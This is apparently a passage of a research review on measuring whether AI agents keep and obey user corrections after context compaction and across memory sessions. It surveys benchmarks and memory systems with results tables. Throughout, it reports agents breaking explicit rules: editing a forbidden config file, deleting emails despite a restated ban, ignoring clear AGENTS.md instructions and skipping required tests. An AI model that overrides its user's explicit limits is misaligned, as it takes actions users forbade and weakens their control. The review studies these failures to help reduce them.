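In the web shop, the tester saves the conversation, the project files, the environment variables and the agent's notes once the agent has restored `config.yaml` and moved the payment limit into the environment. Every continuation starts from this copy and receives the same later requests. The program compacts the history whenever it reaches 160,000 tokens in half of the continuations and keeps the full history in the rest, which for many tasks fits in a window of a million tokens.

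After each compaction, the tester copies the project and reruns the test that caught the original error. Here, that test checks whether the payment limit is back in the config file. The uncompacted runs get the same test after the same requests. The agent must not see the results, because a failed test would act as a fresh correction.

The original test detects only whether the agent has undone its repair. An agent might leave the payment limit alone but still put the newsletter setting in `config.yaml`. Detecting that mistake requires a new probe after the compaction, with its own check of the file.

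The uncompacted runs are essential because agents also break working code without compaction. In *SecondChance*, models sometimes undid a repair. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), which studied how a project's recorded history of changes affects repairs, found that 25.6% of repair attempts broke tests that had previously passed, rising to 28.4% with a coarser history. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a task can fail after compaction for unrelated reasons. If the payment limit returned to the config file in 12 of 100 compacted runs and 5 of 100 uncompacted ones, compaction would account for only 7 of the 12 percentage points.

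Two more branches would help locate the cause. In one, the tester adds the developer's correction to the summary. If the error disappears, the missing correction caused it, not some other lost detail. The other branch starts from a state saved just before the fifth compaction, which isolates that compaction's effect. Otherwise, the result combines the effects of all five.

### How close published tests come

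*CompAct-Bench*, published in November 2026, restores saved states on 200 tasks: 79 web searches, 96 coding tasks and 25 office tasks. Twelve models each summarised the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued each task three times from each summary. The continuations succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% of the time with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best summariser.

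The agent had solved each of these tasks in all three attempts before compaction, but that is a weaker baseline than an uncompacted branch. Each continuation could take only as many steps as one successful run had needed from that point. An agent with its full history might also sometimes exceed that limit, so compaction may not account for all of the drop from 100% to 56.7%. The benchmark also compacts only once, passes on the original task instruction word for word, and contains no user corrections.

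Min and colleagues did include an uncompacted branch. At 590 points where an agent compacted its context, they restored the state of the applications and let the agent continue with and without the new summary, for 4,640 continuations of at most five actions each. With the new summary, about 11 more of every 100 first actions failed, and the agent repeated more of its earlier tool calls. The test covers later compactions as well as first ones, but in those cases both branches contain the earlier summary, so it measures the added effect of each compaction and not the accumulated loss.

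A few actions may be enough to reveal many errors in a summary. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent keep working from the full history while a model writes the summary, then checks the summary against what the agent did in the meantime. In its coding tasks, 88% of the first visible deviations caused by a bad summary appeared within three steps. In one example, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file but leave them in another. The summary changed this to removing the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. But if a summary drops a ban on editing the config file, the error may not show until the next feature that needs a setting, perhaps hours later, and a short check would miss it.

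Woolford and Suzuki (2026) ran the published test closest to the full check in *Wait...what was I doing?*. In the original session, an agent had to remove stray line breaks from text copied out of a terminal program. It worked out that it could do this by changing the program's own copy function. After the history was compacted, the agent decided that this was impossible, built a workaround and told the user so. The researchers restored the session to the moment before that compaction and continued it 35 times with each of three compaction methods. The agent kept its plan in 24, 12 and 13 of the 35 runs with each method, and in all 15 runs without compaction.

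In six of the uncompacted runs, the agent raised the same doubts about its plan and settled them again, usually at once. After compaction, it often failed to settle them. With the agent program's default method, 26 of 35 summaries stated flatly that the plan could not work, although the agent had concluded the opposite. A summary could likewise keep a mistaken belief and lose the user's correction of it. The rates are weak evidence about other sessions, because the researchers chose this one after seeing the agent lose its plan. Woolford also designed the most successful of the three methods.

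Woolford and Suzuki describe another benchmark, confusingly named Compact-Bench. In it, Sun and colleagues (2026) continued software repairs from the same files with either the full history or only a summary. The summaries could keep the right file and code but lose the progress needed to finish the repair.

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have run the branching check on a user's correction. In Woolford and Suzuki's session, the agent came up with the plan itself, and no user had corrected an error before the branch. Real coding sessions contain many corrections that a tester could start from, but only if the tester can restore the project's files as they were just after the fix.

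## Remembering a correction and acting on it

An agent may put the newsletter setting in `config.yaml` even though the rule against editing that file is still in its notes. A tester can't tell from the edit alone whether the agent never opened the note, read the rule but put finishing the feature first, or decided that a rule about payment settings didn't cover newsletters. The program running the agent could also have lost the correction. If the agent leaves the file alone, it could be acting out of habit rather than remembering the correction.

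Better storage would help an agent that lost the rule, but not one that read the rule and broke it. To tell these failures apart, a tester has to control what the agent can read and measure both recall and compliance for the same correction.

### Recall and compliance for the same preference

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, gave agents two tests for each of 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented users. One is a direct question, such as whether the user has any seasonal allergies. The other is a task in which the preference matters but isn't mentioned, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with a pollen allergy. A language model judges whether the agent's answer takes more account of the preference than the answer the agent's own model gives without any memory. This comparison is meant to avoid giving an agent credit for something it would have done anyway.

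The table shows what each combination of results could mean. The counts are calculated from the published rates and cover preferences that users stated outright, for two models that had the whole history in context.

| | Follows the preference in the task | Does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls it when asked | The memory worked, or the agent complied out of habit (GPT-4o 375, Gemini 3.1 Flash 715) | The agent overlooked it during the task, gave priority to something else or judged that it did not apply (GPT-4o 615, Gemini 280) |
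| Does not recall it | Habit, or a clue elsewhere, such as the surrounding code (GPT-4o 2, Gemini 4) | The preference was lost, or the question failed to retrieve it (GPT-4o 8, Gemini 1) |

Both models recalled at least 99% of the preferences, so a test of recall alone would rate them as equally good. Feng and colleagues compare them by utilization rate:

utilization rate = preferences recalled and followed ÷ all preferences recalled

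This was 38% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 72% for Gemini.

The utilization rate can still include lucky answers. In one setting, users had mentioned their preferences only in passing and the agent found old conversations by keyword search. The agent followed 11.3% of the preferences it could recall and about 12% of those it could not (calculated as in the table), so recall made no difference there. Some answers may have passed because the judge happened to prefer them, or because searching with the picnic request found a conversation that searching with the direct question had missed. A tester should therefore also report compliance for the preferences the agent could not recall.

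### Asking about a correction is also a reminder

The recall question "What did I tell you about the config file?" names the file, and the agent's answer adds the rule to the end of the prompt. If the newsletter task comes next, the agent has just restated the rule it is supposed to apply without a reminder.

Reminders can have a large effect. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three models followed formatting instructions 2–21% less often when they also had another task to do. A prompt that emphasised the instructions and repeated them at the end brought compliance back to 90–100%. The recall question may have a smaller effect because it doesn't state the rule, but an agent that answers correctly states the rule in its answer.

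Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the two tests in separate sessions. A tester can do the same by copying a saved session, then asking the question in one copy and setting the task in the other. Asking after the task in the same session doesn't affect how the agent does the task, but it may distort the answer because the agent has already seen its own edit.

Asking the question can also overstate what the agent had available during the task. Many memory systems use the user's message as a search query, and a question about the config file will match a note about that file better than a request for a newsletter will. The safest way to measure access is to check the text the agent received while working.

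In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this text for assistants that had to learn how their users liked to be helped. Three memory systems that search for relevant entries supplied an applicable preference in 7 of 334 prompts. A notes file that the assistant always read in full did so in 60 of 111. In one case, all four memories contained a user's objection to an unprompted reminder, but only the assistant with the notes file received the objection before deciding whether to contact the user again.

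### Conditions that separate the explanations

A tester can run the same task under four conditions that differ in how the correction reaches the agent.

| Condition | What the agent receives | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | The task alone | Compliance out of habit |
| Correction retrieved from memory | Whatever the memory system returns | Compliance after any losses in storage and retrieval |
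| Correction placed in context | The correction itself, with the task | Compliance when access is certain |
| Correction plus an execution-time check | The correction, and a warning or block if the work breaks it | Compliance when the agent also learns of its violations |

If agents comply much more often when the correction is in context than when they rely on retrieved memories, the problem is probably in the memory system. Violations that remain with the correction in context need another explanation. The agent may have thought the rule did not apply, which the tester can check by adding a version of the correction that explicitly covers every new feature. If the agent follows that version but not the original, it had probably misjudged the scope.

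The run without a correction can also show that a message had no influence. In one case in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), four agents with the complete conversation sent a report without asking for confirmation. The researchers removed the user's earlier response and retested three of the agents, and all three still sent the report without asking.

Placing a correction next to the task makes it both available and more prominent. *Leto* (2026), which introduces a memory system of that name, shows how much prominence can matter on PrefEval, the benchmark of preferences such as disliking jazz. With the full history in context, the preference was always present, but the agent followed it in only 3.3% of cases. Leto instead puts preferences in a short standing profile. The preference was detectable in 84% of the contexts Leto produced, and the agent followed it in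 64% of those.

Feng and colleagues used a similar method to locate failures in Mem0, a system that extracts short facts from conversations and retrieves them later. They took 722 cases in which the agent had answered the recall question correctly but ignored the preference in the task. When they inserted the original conversation, 30.7% of these cases succeeded, so they attributed those failures to retrieval. Another 53.0% succeeded only when they inserted a plain statement of the preference, and they interpreted those failures as failures of comprehension. The other 16.2% failed even with the plain statement.

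For preferences that the user had stated outright, which most resemble corrections, retrieval accounted for 48.7% of the failures. In these retrieval failures, the agent seemed to know the preference and ignore it, but it had not received the relevant conversation during the task. The share attributed to comprehension may be too high, because a one-line statement is also a stronger reminder than a long conversation. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the proportions may differ for current agents.

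Newer models can also fail to carry out a preference they have just been told. Li and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, select a setting such as "terse" before replying. For the five settings hardest to carry out, telling the model the user's preference raised correct selections from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that followed the preference well rose only from 24% to 59%. One model selected the setting for hiding its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. For the other 25 settings, 95% of replies were good when the model had selected correctly, so most failures involved a few habits, such as saying too much.

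### Twenty-nine checks from one user's records

Zhou and colleagues compared these kinds of access using real corrections. They started with 32 transcripts, each roughly a million tokens long, covering about two months of one person's work with coding agents. The transcripts contained 142 cases in which the agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. The researchers turned 19 of them into test tasks with 29 preference checks on matters such as cleaning up files, working methods and style. They built the agents' memories and rules from the other 123 cases.

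One correction read, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." The later task did not mention debug files, and the agent passed only if its final workspace contained none. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

| What the agent received | Compliance | Gain over no rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% | |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% | 10.9 points |
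| All 29 rules, written as ordinary text | 55.0% | 23.4 points |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% | 22.4 points |
| The relevant rules with explicit criteria and checks | 70.1% | 38.5 points |

The agents failed 45% of the checks even with every rule in context, so neither storage nor retrieval can explain those failures. Removing the irrelevant rules did not help, so they were probably not the main cause either. In some failures, the agent recognised the preference but treated it as less important than completing the task.

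The gap between Mem0 and the full set of rules is harder to interpret. People wrote the 29 rules, while Mem0 extracted its own memories, so the difference reflects the quality of the text as well as how much of it reached the agent. The 70.1% result also combines two changes, more precise rules and checks of the agents' work against those rules.

Compliance levels may differ for other corrections, because Zhou and colleagues selected preferences that had caused this user repeated trouble, which favours rules that are hard for agents to follow. The sample is also small. Six models and 29 checks give 174 results per condition, so the difference between the all-rules and relevant-rules conditions is about two results.

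### Learning from corrections, then working without them

TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built in response, turns a correction into a rule and, where possible, a check:

1. A language model decides whether the user's message contains a lasting requirement and records its scope, conditions and exceptions.
2. The model compares the requirement with the existing rules and adds or revises a rule if necessary.
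3. TellOnce prepares a check. A word limit gets a short program, while a rule that needs interpretation gets criteria for a language-model judge.
4. TellOnce tests the check on three to nine invented examples and activates it only if every verdict is right. A clear rule without a reliable check remains as written guidance.
5. In later tasks, TellOnce selects the relevant rules and runs their checks before actions, after file changes and before the final answer. It can block an action or ask the agent to revise its work.

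The main experiment used ClawArena, where agents answer questions and complete tasks in a workspace whose contents change over time, and the travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena. During learning, a language model played three users with different preferences and corrected what the agent actually did, at most once per question. Zhou and colleagues had separately compared the simulated user's corrections with those of real people.

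The researchers then froze each agent's memory and gave it new tasks without further corrections. In this delayed-probe test, agents without memory did the same tasks as a control. PGMem, the strongest of the competing systems, organises memories of the user in a graph. The first four columns of figures show violation rates, the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable preference. The last two show the percentage of questions solved.

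| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce | Task score, no memory | Task score, TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
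| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Travel planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 | 53.4 |

Violation rates were 23 to 65 percentage points lower with TellOnce than without memory, and 3 to 17 points lower with Mem0. Task scores with TellOnce ranged from 1.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher than without memory.

The experiment could favour TellOnce because the same model, GPT-6 Luna, generated the users' corrections, ran the language-model checks during the tasks and scored the final violations. Scoring was blind to which system had produced an answer, but if the model wrongly accepts an answer during a check, it may accept it again when scoring. TellOnce also used extra computation for its checks and revisions, and the comparison did not adjust for this. Its smallest advantage over PGMem, 3.0 points for Sol on travel planning,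 is well within the variation between the three simulated users.

### What the rules and checks each contributed

Zhou and colleagues also gave agents the rules that TellOnce had learned, but without TellOnce's checks. The violation rates in this test show how much of the effect came from the text of the rules alone.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | All rules as text | Relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
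|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Travel planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

In five of the six settings, the written rules reduced violations more than the checks did. For Luna on ClawArena, supplying all the rules as text lowered the violation rate by 45.2 percentage points, selecting the relevant ones lowered it by 4.8, and the checks lowered it by 15.1. The written rules alone did much better than Mem0, which left Luna with a violation rate of 83.1%, so much of Mem0's worse result seems to come from what it stored or retrieved rather than from agents ignoring clear instructions.

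The checks still mattered on ClawArena, where agents with the relevant rules in context broke a preference on half or more of the questions. On travel planning, agents given the same kind of text had violation rates of only 14–17%, so the checks had less to correct. How often agents ignore an available rule evidently depends on the task and the model.

Most of the checks' benefit on ClawArena came before the final answer. Luna's violation rate had already fallen to 36.8% before the last round of revisions, which lowered it by another 2.1 points. The checks had probably changed the agent's earlier actions or the files it produced.

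Many rules cannot be checked. In a separate test of 31 correctly specified rules, the program could not observe enough to judge 19. TellOnce correctly wrote no checks for those 19 and produced fully validated checks for 8 of the other 12. Selecting the right rules also becomes harder as they accumulate. TellOnce found 93% of the applicable rules in a library of 47 but only 80% in a library of 497, so when a user has given many corrections, some may never reach the agent.

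### When a record of the error makes it more likely

As described earlier, Gumaan found that a record of a failed tool call made small models more likely to repeat it. He measures the effect with a quantity called the corrective gain, where P is the probability that the model writes the failed call:

corrective gain = log P before the attempt − log P after the attempt and its error message

The gain is positive if the record makes repetition less likely. In a simulated office, the gain averaged −17.4 for a whole call, or about −1.03 per token, so the record made repetition more likely, multiplying the odds of each token in the failed call by about 2.8.

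Adding a hint about the right argument to the error message had no measurable effect, while quoting the failed call in the message made repetition somewhat more likely. This effect was larger when the history contained the same failure twice.

Gumaan also tried adding a written instruction not to repeat a call that had already failed, but the probability of repeating it stayed about the same. He then let one model with 0.5 billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks under different treatments.

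| Treatment of a failed call | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a short description | 16% | 33% |
| Keep the call but block its exact text | 8% | 42% |

The drop from 31% to 24% could easily be chance. The prohibition did raise task success, but the experiment doesn't show why. Blocking the exact text clearly reduced repetition but didn't raise task success. In one run, the blocked model repeated the faulty call with pieces of the error message attached. A hook that protects `config.yaml` could have a similar limitation, since an agent that can't edit that file might put the setting in another wrong place.

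The correction in the web shop also includes what the agent should avoid. A tester could compare "Do not touch the config file; put settings in the environment" with "Put settings in the environment" alone. Gumaan's results don't predict how a current coding agent would respond, because he tested only small models and the effect was weaker in the larger models within each family.

### Vague rules and reasonable trade-offs

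The gap between recall and compliance may overstate how often agents disregard their users. Some rules are too vague to follow reliably, and an agent may have good reason to put the current task first.

Vague instructions are common in practice. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, extracted 14,902 instructions from files such as `AGENTS.md`. Only 59% were both explicit and concrete enough to act on. Where the researchers could check compliance in agents' later code changes, agents tended to follow an instruction either consistently or never. Small numbers explain part of this split, because about a quarter of the instructions they evaluated applied to only one code change and so could only have a compliance rate of 0% or 100%.

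But agents also break clear rules. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, told agents to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function they added or changed. They tried four wordings on 86 tasks and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
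| Direct instruction: "Add the comment…" | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| The same instruction with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Condition: "If you add or modify…" | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Prohibition: "Never add or modify… without…" | 70.7% | 17.3% |

Wording made a large difference, especially for Sonnet. But Opus still broke the direct version of the rule, which is hard to misunderstand, in 22% of sessions. The agent in the inbox experiment also deleted emails in 13% of the sessions where the user had just restated the ban. The results for conditional wording suggest that stating when a rule applies, as TellOnce does, may make some agents less likely to follow it.

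Some violations do look like a choice between competing demands. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, asked four agents to fix problems in open-source projects, some of which banned AI-written contributions. No agent declined the work when it had to find the rule itself. When the instruction file quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs and the other agents never did. When a message named the broken rule and asked for a correction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 runs, the highest rate of the four. A ban on AI contributions contradicts the user's request, so an agent could reasonably follow the user.

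Other rules in the same study required the agent to run certain tests before submitting its work. Quoting the rule hardly changed compliance. Sonnet ran at least one of the required tests in 42% of runs with or without the quotation. After feedback on the violation, compliance reached 90–100% across the four agents. A conflict with the task can explain why agents ignored the bans, but they skipped these tests even though running them does not conflict with fixing the problem.

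A user's correction also differs from a third party's rule in that it responds to something the agent did. A developer who bans edits to `config.yaml` has seen the agent edit the file and decided against it. If the agent later thinks it needs to edit the file, it can ask the developer. The TellOnce results also suggest that most violations brought little benefit, since agents broke far fewer preferences with almost no change in their task scores. Those scores don't count the extra time or computation that compliance may require.

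The trade-off can be measured directly. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) gave agents memories that recommended a wrong step and compared each run with the same task without the memory. The agents followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, a rate that varied little between models. The cost of doing so is the average drop in task success over the tasks in which the agent complied:

damage per compliance = average of (success without the memory − success with it)

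A tester could calculate the same figure for a user's correction. If the agent completes tasks as often when it obeys the ban on `config.yaml` as when it was never given the ban, then the need to complete the task is a weak reason for breaking it.

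## Benchmarks that span several sessions

Most of the experiments described so far test how one instruction affects one later task. Someone who works with the same agent for months gives it hundreds of facts, preferences and corrections, changes some of them, and expects the agent to act on the current ones. Several benchmarks simulate this longer relationship. Their scores are not good measures of correction retention, because in most of the benchmarks no user ever corrects the agent, and only two of the six newer ones discussed here compare the agent with a copy that has no memory.

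### Earlier sessions, a gap and a later demand

A multi-session benchmark gives the agent information in earlier sessions, runs other sessions, and then makes a request that the agent can meet only by using that information. The dates in the conversations advance without weeks of real waiting, so the length of the gap is the number of sessions in between.

Researchers prepare the earlier sessions in two ways. They can write the conversations in advance and have the tested agent read or store them. Every agent then gets the same history, but the corrections in it respond to mistakes the tested agent didn't make. Alternatively, the agent can work through the earlier sessions itself. A user can then correct the agent's own errors, though each agent ends up with a different history.

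The agent should start the later session with an empty context. If the researchers paste the earlier sessions into the prompt, the agent needs no persistent memory, and the result depends on how well the model reads a long text. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for mixing up these two abilities.

The later demand can be a question, a request for advice or a task. Questions are the easiest to score, but the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that they evaluate what an agent has stored only after the fact. An agent may answer correctly even if it ignored the same information while working.

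### Questions about what the user said

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024, set the pattern for tests in which the agent gets a long series of conversations and then answers questions about them. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) reports that a LoCoMo history has up to 35 sessions but only about 9,000 tokens, which any current model can read at once. A LongMemEval history has 40 to 50 sessions and about 115,000 tokens.

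Most of the questions need very little of that history. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, counted the sessions that contain the evidence for each answer. Two or fewer earlier sessions were enough for 94% of the questions in LoCoMo and 85% of those in LongMemEval.

LongMemEval also has knowledge-update questions, which come closest to corrections. The user states a fact in one session and a new value in another, and the agent must give the current value. Uddin and colleagues counted at most two sessions involved in any change. In the web shop, the developer might first say that the payment service waits 10 seconds and later that it waits 30. An agent that answers "30 seconds" has used the newer statement.

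Uddin and colleagues built Memora to include many more changes. A program simulates the lives of ten fictional users and records every preference, activity and goal that each user adds, changes or drops. Language models turn each simulated session into a conversation, and three other models check that the conversation contains the intended change and no invented ones. On average, each user has 155 sessions in a simulated week, 615 in a month and 1,991 in a quarter. About a third of the recorded operations are updates or deletions.

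The 600 questions fall into three groups. Remembering questions ask for stored information, such as a project summary. Reasoning questions require a calculation using information from several sessions, such as how much of a grocery budget is left. Recommending questions ask for a suggestion that fits the user's current tastes.

Each question has two lists of criteria: current information that the answer must contain, and outdated information that it must leave out. Three language models vote on every criterion, and their verdicts agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time. The score, called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, subtracts a penalty for outdated information:

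score = max(0, presence accuracy − λ × (1 − absence accuracy))

Presence accuracy is the share of required items that the answer contains, and absence accuracy is the share of outdated items that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated items divided by the total number of items. Suppose a project summary should contain four current items and omit two old ones, so λ is 1/3. If an agent includes three current items and one old one, its presence accuracy is 0.75 and its absence accuracy is 0.5. Its score is 0.75 − 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.58.

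The weighting makes the penalty small when a question has only one outdated item. An agent that lists nine current items and the one the user withdrew still scores 0.90, though the answer would be wrong for a user who explicitly asked the agent to drop that item.

The table gives scores out of 100 for one language model given as much of the history as fits in its context, and for three memory systems that all used GPT-4o-mini to answer. Each cell shows the score after a week and after a quarter.

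| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, history in context | 25 → 23 | 55 → 53 | 5 → 1 |
| A-Mem | 72 → 41 | 35 → 35 | 2 → 5 |
| LangMem | 71 → 39 | 49 → 34 | 30 → 11 |
| MemoBase | 44 → 15 | 69 → 46 | 18 → 1 |

Memory systems helped most with remembering, but as the history grew, they lost much of that advantage and relied on outdated information more often. The average penalty for the six memory systems Uddin and colleagues tested rose from 18 points after a week to 29 after a quarter, out of a maximum of 300 across the three kinds of question. The penalty also changed the ranking. After a month, MemoryOS and A-Mem were ahead of Nemori on presence accuracy alone, but both fell behind it once outdated answers were penalized.

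For language models without a memory system, the penalty fell from 33 points to 18 over the same period. This happened because the older sessions no longer fitted in the context window, so the models could not repeat what was in them. A falling error rate can therefore mean that an agent has lost both the old information and the correction.

### Facts that keep changing

Zhu and colleagues followed the same facts over time in the AgingBench benchmark. A generator plants facts in ordinary conversations about topics such as research, household matters or a software project. Some facts never change, while others change repeatedly. In one long history, the user moves to a new coworking space 40 times. The main experiments use histories of 50 sessions and question the agent at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. A program compares each answer with the value that was current at that point,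 so scoring needs no judge.

The table shows two kinds of loss at session 50 for two models that each maintained the memory and answered from it. An outdated answer gives an earlier value of a fact that has since changed. A missing fact never changed but is no longer anywhere in memory.

| Memory system | Outdated answers, GPT-4o-mini | Outdated answers, GPT-6 Luna | Missing facts, GPT-4o-mini | Missing facts, GPT-6 Luna |
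|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over raw transcripts | 57% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| MemoryOS | 87% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 87% | 35% | 10% | 8% |
| SimpleMem | 43% | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 50% | 6% | 76% | 9% |
| Notes rewritten to fit a fixed budget | 19% | 4% | 88% | 97% |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts, but they often retrieve an outdated value. When the model keeps rewriting its notes, they mostly hold the newest value but lose facts the user mentioned only once. A stronger model helped when it wrote the notes itself, but hardly at all when a search engine chose what it read.

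The ban on editing `config.yaml` resembles the facts that never change, since the developer states it once and has no reason to update it. Repeatedly rewritten notes might therefore keep revised facts up to date but still lose prohibitions. This is a guess, because AgingBench contains no prohibitions or other corrections of the agent's behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model that maintains the memory at session 30, as happens when a provider upgrades an agent. Search-based systems kept their facts. But in the budgeted notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written, the share of stored facts still present at session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than without the replacement. If an agent goes back to an old habit after an upgrade, this kind of loss may be the cause.

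Every agent in the study had some memory or history. The lack of a comparison agent with neither matters less here than it would elsewhere, because the answers are invented names and numbers, such as "ZenCubicle", that a model could hardly guess. Zhu and colleagues compared changing facts with unchanging ones and gave some agents the full history. At session 50, with the full history, GPT-6 Luna correctly answered 94% of the questions about unchanging facts, while GPT-4o-mini answered only 8%. Older models can therefore fail such a test even when nothing has been lost from memory.

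The main scores come from direct questions such as "Who is my current nutritionist?" Another test had the agent draft an email to the nutritionist, which requires the same name. The memory systems tested were less accurate on this task, even at the earliest checkpoints. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing name. Zhu and colleagues conclude that scores on direct questions are roughly an upper limit on how reliably an agent uses its memory when doing tasks.

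### Advice that fits the user

An agent can do well on requests for advice without remembering anything, because a generic suggestion may happen to suit the user. Memora's recommending scores show signs of this. GPT-5.2 scored 55 after a week and 53 after a quarter, although by then it could no longer read most of the history. Uddin and colleagues explain that many suggestions are acceptable and that a model can infer likely tastes from the conversations it still has. Their main results don't include a run without history, so it is unclear how many of those 53 points depend on memory.

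Even with the best memory system, outdated preferences caused 16 of the 25 wrong recommendations examined. In one case, the user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography.

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 users, each with three preferences about how the agent should help, such as short replies with the key points at the end. In every session, the user brings a new problem in mathematics, logic, medicine or general knowledge and keeps a draft answer that the agent cannot see. If a reply is helpful and follows the preferences, the user improves the draft. If it breaks a preference, the user objects, states the preference and leaves the draft unchanged. A session ends when the user is satisfied or after ten exchanges.

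The agent begins knowing nothing about the user. After each session, it writes notes on what it has learned about the user's preferences, and it reads them in the next session. Every user completes 20 sessions for each of five sets of problems, for a total of 10,000 sessions per agent. Mehri and colleagues ran the same models without notes as a control.

| Agent | Times the user had to state a preference, per session | Problems solved | Messages per session |
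|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no memory | 2.98 | 41.8% | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Mem0 | 2.19 | 43.3% | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with notes on preferences | 1.96 | 46.4% | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no memory | 2.67 | 36.2% | 14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with notes on preferences | 2.62 | 35.2% | 14.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with notes, after training to write them | 2.01 | 39.6% | 14.0 |

When the Llama agent had notes, the user had to state a preference 1.02 fewer times per session, a drop of 34%. Part of this drop comes from shorter conversations, which give the agent fewer chances to break a preference, and the drop per message is about 28%. The small Qwen model gained almost nothing from its notes until the researchers trained it to write better ones, which suggests that its earlier notes had left out what the user wanted.

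These figures approximate a retention gain, but they don't isolate the effect of a single correction. The user repeats a preference whenever the agent breaks it, so by the tenth session the user may have stated it many times. The count also includes violations that follow a reminder in the same session, which are failures of uptake or compliance. A cleaner measure would check only the first reply of each session against preferences the user stated in earlier sessions.

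A study with 19 people supports the main result. By the third session, the median coding conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. Participants also reported that the agent followed a remembered preference less well than one they had just restated, and that memory helped less when the kind of task changed between sessions. Both reports match the results of the delayed-probe tests with reminders and with less similar tasks.

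### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo do poorly once they have to act on what they remember. The benchmark has 701 tasks, averaging about seven subtasks each. Every subtask is a separate session and depends on earlier ones. For example, an agent that bought a television in one session must later choose a stand that fits it. In the travel tasks, the agent plans a trip for one person, then other travellers join one at a time with requests such as dinner with Rebecca on the second day.

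The agent learns the results of its actions from the simulated shop, search engine or other environment. No user corrects it. For thirteen combinations of model and memory system, the share of tasks solved was as follows:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Lowest and highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buying products that fit together | 150 | 0–12% |
| Planning a group trip | 270 | 0% |
| Web search with growing conditions | 221 | 2–28% |
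| Mathematical derivations | 40 | 11–25% |
| Physics derivations | 20 | 25–60% |

Agents can score this low without having forgotten anything, partly because a single wrong product fails the whole task. A small GPT-5-series model with the complete history in its prompt chose 58% of the products correctly but completed only 1% of the shopping tasks. If its choices were independent, it would get all six products right in only about 4% of tasks (0.58^6).

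The tasks are also hard apart from their demands on memory. No agent solved any travel task, even when it received the earlier sessions word for word. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel tasks with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, every memory system scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit for each request the plan satisfied. Scores that low don't show which memory systems are better.

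He and colleagues removed web searches that an agent could complete in one go, so the remaining ones should require some memory. Averaged over all domains, the same model solved 16% of tasks with the full history, 12–14% with dedicated memory systems and 17–20% with systems that search the old transcripts. These differences show which way of storing the history is more useful for these tasks, but the main results include no agent without memory, so they don't show how much memory helped in any of these cases.

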